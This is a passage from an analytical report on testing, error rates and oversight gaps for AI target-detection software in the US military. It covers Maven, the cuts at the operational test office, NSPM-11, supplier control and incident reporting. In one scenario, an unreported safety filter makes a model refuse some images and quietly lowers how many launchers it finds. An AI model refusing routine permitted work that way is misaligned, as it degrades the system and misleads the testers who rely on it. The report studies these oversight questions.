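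Rerunning a test of 30,000 image tiles would cost roughly $480, at 1,590 tokens per tile and $10 per million tokens. New images from realistic flights would cost far more, and testers need some for each new version because repeated use makes a hidden test set less reliable. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change and keep the old version available until testing ends. Maven's move from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok would have required a complete new test, since no results from one company's model carry over to another's. The Pentagon has not published results of such a test, and its goal of deploying new models within 30 days leaves little time for one.

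A commercial model could therefore meet most of the requirements if a programme froze it, restricted it and tested it for one task. The tests would establish its error rate, which might still be too high. A general assistant that anyone can ask anything can't meet the requirements in its present form.

### What commercial models could add

Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models need new kinds of tests because, unlike a fixed detector, they do many tasks and keep changing. These qualities are also the main reason to use them.

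A commercial model can often identify a combine harvester without further training, while a detector with no class for harvesters may label it a launcher. The commercial model can also use evidence that a detector can't, such as a sign, a map label or a report that a building has become a school. And it may improve much faster than a military programme can retrain its own networks. Michael told reporters that the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. The models in Roboflow's June comparison already have successors, so a poor result from last year is weak evidence against using a commercial model today.

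The most promising use of a commercial model is probably to check a detector's reports. The model then doesn't have to search hundreds of mostly empty tiles, and the detector keeps its adjustable threshold. For the drone that barely met its requirements, the table shows what might happen if a commercial model removed the reports it classified as false while keeping 95% of the real launchers.

| | False reports per hour | Launchers per hour | Share correct | Analyst time at two minutes each |
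|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 15 | 1.6 | 10% | 33 minutes |
| Model removes 80% of false reports | 3 | 1.5 | 34% | 9 minutes |
| Model removes 40% of false reports | 9 | 1.5 | 14% | 21 minutes |

The difference between the last two rows depends largely on whether the model and the detector make the same mistakes. A commercial model trained on different data may well make different ones, which would be an advantage over a second military detector trained on the same images as the first. But a blurred image may still mislead both the model and the detector, and enlarging it gives the model more tokens for the object without adding detail.

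A model that can only remove reports can't create a false alarm, so using it this way is much safer than letting it search for targets. But it can still remove a real launcher. If the detector finds 80% of launchers and the model keeps 95% of those, the combined system finds 76%, which is below the required 80%. The programme could avoid this by having the model move doubtful reports to the bottom of the analyst's list instead of deleting them. Analysts would then need enough time to reach the bottom of the list, at least on a random sample of days, so that testers could count the launchers among the doubtful reports.

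## Gaps in who must test, who checks and who must report

The Pentagon can find out how many launchers a commercial model ranks at the bottom of an analyst's list only if someone checks the low-ranked items. No published American rule clearly assigns that check to anyone. The test manual leaves out generative AI, NGA's accreditation concerns the supplier's procedures, and the unit that uses the software is busy looking for targets. Several other jobs that matter for false detections are also not clearly assigned to anyone, or are assigned to organizations with too few people to do them.

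### Software that proposes targets

Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. The scope clause is in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a copy held in AGORA, a public database of AI rules. If the launcher-hunting drone carries a missile and attacks any launcher it finds in a valley, the officials have to consider its test results before fielding. They don't have to do so if the same detector sends its detections to a platform like Maven, where users may approve hundreds of strikes a day. A person checks each target in that case, which is a fair reason for lighter rules. But the platform can spread one detector's mistakes across a whole war, and the directive doesn't require anyone to measure those mistakes.

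The office that manages the platform would naturally hold that duty. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven Smart System a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. But the models come from several other organisations. The office could confirm that the yellow boxes appear in the right part of the map without learning how many are wrong in a country where the models have never run.

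The CSIS paper proposes treating software that directs a strike as a weapon in its own right. The directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does. CSIS argues that officials apply this definition only to drones and munitions, although software increasingly fuses sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. Its proposed definition covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets on its own, whether it runs inside a munition or on a server.

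In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions, and a software platform called Delta coordinates them. CSIS wants the United States to build something comparable soon.

The proposed definition would still leave out much of what Maven does today, because a person approves each strike. The paper also describes a much wider scope that would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction.

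| Arrangement | Directive as officials now apply it | CSIS's definition | CSIS's wider description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software lists targets and a person approves each strike | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Software assigns targets to drones and launches them without asking | Unclear | Inside | Inside |
| A drone attacks any launcher in a valley | Inside | Inside | Inside |

Only the wider description would close the gap for software that proposes targets, but it might also cover a program that schedules fuel for bombers.

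Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for smaller changes. It agrees that AI now shapes decisions made long before a weapon fires. It recommends that the Pentagon specify where such software belongs and more clearly define the "specific target group" that an operator can select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

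The number of false detections depends heavily on the size of the area searched. A tank formation driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its starting point after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. At the drone requirement's limit of 0.05 false alarms per square kilometre, searching that area could produce about 16 false alarms. If the formation had stayed within one square kilometre, the expected number would have been 0.05.

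Just Security also notes that some weapons can already operate autonomously but need an operator's approval because of policy or settings. Anduril's chief executive described the company's Altius drone this way in 2023. Changing the setting removes the human reviewer without changing the detector. In the earlier example, removing the careful analyst would result in 20 times as many false targets.

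CSIS is right that the errors often arise in software far from the weapon. But the full senior review doesn't suit a platform whose models sometimes need retraining overnight, because three senior officials can't examine every version. A narrower duty to measure error rates for any software whose output can enter a target list would address false detections without classifying the software as a weapon.

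A Senate draft comes fairly close to this. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would require the systems to keep records of the data and logic behind their target selection (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also write the directive's review process into law and add testing criteria. Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision meant to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

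A Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software, and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". The second claim goes further than the directive, which lets officials approve fully autonomous weapons. Holding operators responsible for a strike also doesn't ensure that they know the system's error rate.

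### Cuts at the operational test office

The services' own test organisations carry out most operational tests, while DOT&E checks their plans and judges the results. Its director reports to the defence secretary and Congress, so the people who bought a system can't simply overrule an unwelcome finding.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the congressional auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The officers thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

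A stop-work order on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and officers lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified programmes. Breaking Defense also reports that gaps in expertise emerged in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that can cause false tracks.

GAO's charts show 126 civilian positions before the order and 30 afterwards, according to a letter that members of both armed services committees sent Hegseth in August (U.S. Senate, 2026). These figures include administrative staff but not military staff. Breaking Defense reports that 106 of the 126 positions were filled.

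Sources disagree about how many programmes remained on the list. The letter cites GAO for a fall from 265 programmes to 173, while Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the office removed 90. The letter is probably right, because taking 90 from 265 leaves 175, which is close to 173. By its figures, the office went from about two programmes per civilian position to nearly six. The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes that left the list, so the fall doesn't mean that 92 active weapons lost their outside check.

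An officer overseeing six programmes can still ask whether a test plan includes a false-alarm limit. Finding out whether the test images came from the same field as the training images takes more time and probably some knowledge of machine learning.

Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts, writing that an internal review had found functions that slowed the delivery of weapons and that the changes would save $300 million a year. The case for removing a layer of review is strongest for equipment that the services' testers know well, and weaker for AI, because the outside check has to catch mistakes in how a programme chose its own data. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had not justified the reorganisation by May 2026. In June DOT&E was analysing its staffing and workload.

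The cuts also worsen an older gap in oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a route for prototypes and equipment that the services want to field quickly. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the letter, which again cites GAO. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee these programmes in some form. It also raised the idea of a government-run store for digital test data, so that access would no longer depend on a contractor.

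Congress tried to protect the office's budget in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's legal duties. However, the following year's request would cut that budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Meanwhile, the Senate draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. To do that well, the office would need people who understand neural networks.

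The Pentagon is also creating a new buyer, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Officials plan to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of this year. None of the milestones in Vincent's report concerns testing. If the command buys its own drones, someone outside its purchasing staff will have to approve the test plans, and DOT&E, which has shrunk, would be the obvious candidate.

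### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of giving forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It also created a power to waive requirements that don't come from law, and it lists test and certification rules as possible obstacles.

Most of the rules written for AI are not laws. US law requires realistic operational testing before a major weapons programme can go into full production, but the hidden data set and the monitoring after fielding come from a Pentagon manual. Officials could therefore waive the checks designed to catch a model's false detections. Only the general legal duty to test would remain, and an update to existing software may never trigger it.

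Waivers can also be hard for outsiders to see. A provision in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* is meant to make the defence secretary give notice of waivers of that directive, but it doesn't cover waivers of the test manual.

Some useful tests fit into 30 days. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Test | Likely time | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
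| Run the new model on hidden images | Hours or days | Yes |
| Repeat the false-alarm flights in four terrains | 23 flying hours, plus travel and bad weather | Perhaps |
| Watch ten crews use it on realistic missions | Weeks or months | Rarely |
| Fly in summer and winter | At least half a year | No |

If suppliers release models faster than testers can examine them, the test results will always be for an old version. Suppose a new model comes out on the first of every month, the unit installs it within 30 days, and a full test takes 90 days. The results for January's model would arrive in early April, when the unit would already be using March's.

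The best argument for deploying updates quickly is that the old model makes mistakes too. If a new model produces half as many false alarms, delaying it by 90 days doubles the number of false alarms over that period. Maven's poor results in snow improved only after engineers retrained the models, so a rule that made every update wait for a year of trials could do more harm than good.

One compromise is to run the new model in the background while the old one stays in use. If the two disagree on 200 of 10,000 image tiles, reviewers can check those 200 in a day or two and see which model was right more often. This wouldn't reveal mistakes that both models make or show how people respond to the new model's explanations. But it fits the deadline, and a programme could require it without changing any law.

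### What NSPM-11 ordered and what has appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which is meant to speed up the use of AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and until 3 October to help produce standard methods for testing AI.

No updated directive appears to be public. In mid-August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list still showed the January 2023 version. Vincent's December article on the department's plans for autonomous weapons doesn't mention a new one either. The Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it, since the list includes some directives that only people with a department certificate can open.

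The test methods don't appear to be public either, but the agencies may still have met the deadline. The memorandum told the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence to submit the methods to two White House officials. The methods would be published after that review, and only "where appropriate". The NSA specialises mainly in signals intelligence and protecting secret networks, so the methods may be more useful for detecting whether an enemy has tampered with a model than for checking whether it recognises a launcher in snow.

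The memorandum's definitions are at least a useful start. It defines "reliability" as performing as required under given conditions, and "robustness" as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. A test programme based on the definition of robustness would have to include new terrain, new sensors and unfamiliar vehicles, but the memorandum sets no limit on how far performance may fall in those circumstances.

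It also cancelled a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject and the guidance based on it. Under that guidance, agencies were to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. A replacement policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems was due within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the change as a reversal of several oversight requirements.

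In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how new rules might increase the risk to American troops. He asked how the directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a recommendation from AI software. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians, so that the host country would expel US forces. Supporters of the update can answer that the directive dates from January 2023 and that AI has changed a great deal since. CSIS welcomes the new annual review for this reason.

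Congress has ordered related work with longer deadlines. The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models, with a common framework due by June 2027. Section 1513 also requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. A first status report on the security framework was due in mid-June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*. A secure model can still be wrong, so a rule on false detections would fit better with the assessment team's work.

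### Suppliers' control over models

NSPM-11 requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable a model that forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers would then know when a supplier had replaced the version they examined. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that agencies must also test the systems for security and reliability.

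What a supplier reports depends on what it counts as a material change. Suppose it adds a safety filter that makes the model refuse 3% of images, and the software treats a refusal as "no launcher". A system that found 80% of launchers would now find 77.6%, which is below the drone's requirement. The supplier might regard the filter as a minor improvement and not report it. The memorandum also doesn't require a new test before officials approve a change.

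A company that discovers a fault in its model can't withdraw the model without permission, which is sensible in the middle of an operation. But the memorandum doesn't specifically require the company to report the fault. The contracting office could fix this by requiring notice of every known defect as well as every change.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how usage limits can complicate testing. Anthropic resisted contract language that would have allowed the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to Hoodline (2026), which relays reports from AP and CBS News. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation, but the Pentagon still changed suppliers, for reasons unrelated to any measured error rate.

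Anthropic objected partly on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's position is that the government decides how to use what it buys, and the January strategy calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Each side has a point, because a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do but usually hasn't tested the model on secret radar images. When a contract permits any lawful use, testers also don't know which uses to test, and it may be lawful to use a model in snow even if nobody has ever tried it there.

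NSPM-11 could make suppliers more careful about raising concerns over their models' error rates. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test arrangements. A company that only warns about its model's error rate shouldn't fall under the termination rule, but the text doesn't explicitly protect it.

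The government's other remedy is to buy from more companies. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that agencies had 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly add models from several suppliers. This reduces dependence on any one supplier but creates more work for testers. Testing five models on four tasks each, after every monthly update, would take 240 tests a year.

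### Reporting errors and incidents

The Pentagon isn't required to publish how often a particular detector is wrong. The closest rule is the law requiring DOT&E to produce an annual report with an unclassified version. According to the U.S. Senate letter, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026. These reports rarely contained error rates, but they showed when a radar or a fusion network hadn't completed its tests. The lawmakers asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and explain why it removed them.

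The Pentagon says just as little about autonomous weapons. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular system.

The Pentagon has good reason to withhold a detector's results for each condition from the public. If it announced that a detector finds 90% of launchers in the desert and 30% in snow, an enemy would know to park its launchers in snow. But that doesn't justify withholding the figures from Congress, auditors or the units that use the system. The Pentagon could also disclose that it had tested a system independently, and how large the test was, without helping an enemy much.

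Incident reports would reveal some errors that tests miss. The Senate draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Existing reporting rules mostly concern cybersecurity. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) set new rules for protecting national security systems. According to the National Law Review, agencies had until 11 August to update their incident response policies to match new reporting standards. Such rules should lead to a report if an attack altered a model's files, but probably not if a working model made a false detection, such as labelling a bus as a launcher.

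NSPM-11 comes close to filling this gap. It defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analysing unintentional drops in performance, but none of its public orders uses the term. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may use it.

Even that definition would miss many false detections, because a model that has always mistaken a water tanker for a launcher hasn't become worse. The reporting rule would therefore have to cover wrong targets as well as malfunctions. Going by the public evidence, the Minab strike would appear in a repository of wrong targets but not in one limited to AI failures.

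A repository also needs to record how much each unit used the system. Suppose one unit reports 12 wrong labels in 1,000 hours of searching and another reports six in 100 hours. The first has sent twice as many reports, but the second has an error rate five times as high. Commanders who expect to be blamed for every report will send fewer, so a low count may mean that a unit has stopped reporting. Civil aviation reduces this problem by giving some protection from punishment to people who report their own mistakes.

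### Sharing results with allies

Allies that buy American software also need its error rates. Poland could receive an error rate measured on launchers in the Nevada desert when its own forces expect to search forests. To use that rate, it would need to know the model version, the sensor, the threshold, the terrain and the rule for counting false alarms. A NATO standard could require countries to share these details, but each country currently decides what to share.

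Sharing the test images is harder because they show how well a country's sensors work. Countries could instead keep their images and exchange only results. One of the drone's test plans required testers to search 582 square kilometres of each terrain. Five allies could cover this area by searching 120 square kilometres each, if they used the same version and settings in similar terrain.

Political differences make common rules harder to set. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional debate, lists three policy wordings on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase gives testers a standard for how many false reports an operator should be able to catch.

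Countries that host American forces have an interest in the results too. Gallego asked Hegseth whether and how often allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. A host government that learned only that a weapon had passed review would know little about the risk to its civilians.

### European law and the UN talks

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill these gaps, because it exempts military use, whether by an army or a private company. The act can apply to a military system once it moves to civilian use. It requires serious incidents with high-risk systems to be reported to a national authority. A serious accident with a high-risk police system could therefore lead to a report, but the same error in a system used by an army would not.

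The exclusion exists mainly because EU governments remain responsible for their own defence. A civilian regulator would also have trouble judging a secret weapon. But the exclusion leaves each government to decide whether to create a military version of the reporting duty.

Talks at the United Nations haven't created one either. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a group of government experts later took over the work. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks hadn't produced one by this summer, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is, according to Just Security. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a text.

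Nothing the experts have agreed is binding. Their 2019 guiding principles call for risk assessment and mitigation throughout the design, testing and deployment of such weapons, but don't require states to measure false detections, let an outsider check the result or report it. A future treaty limited to weapons that attack without further human action would not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve.
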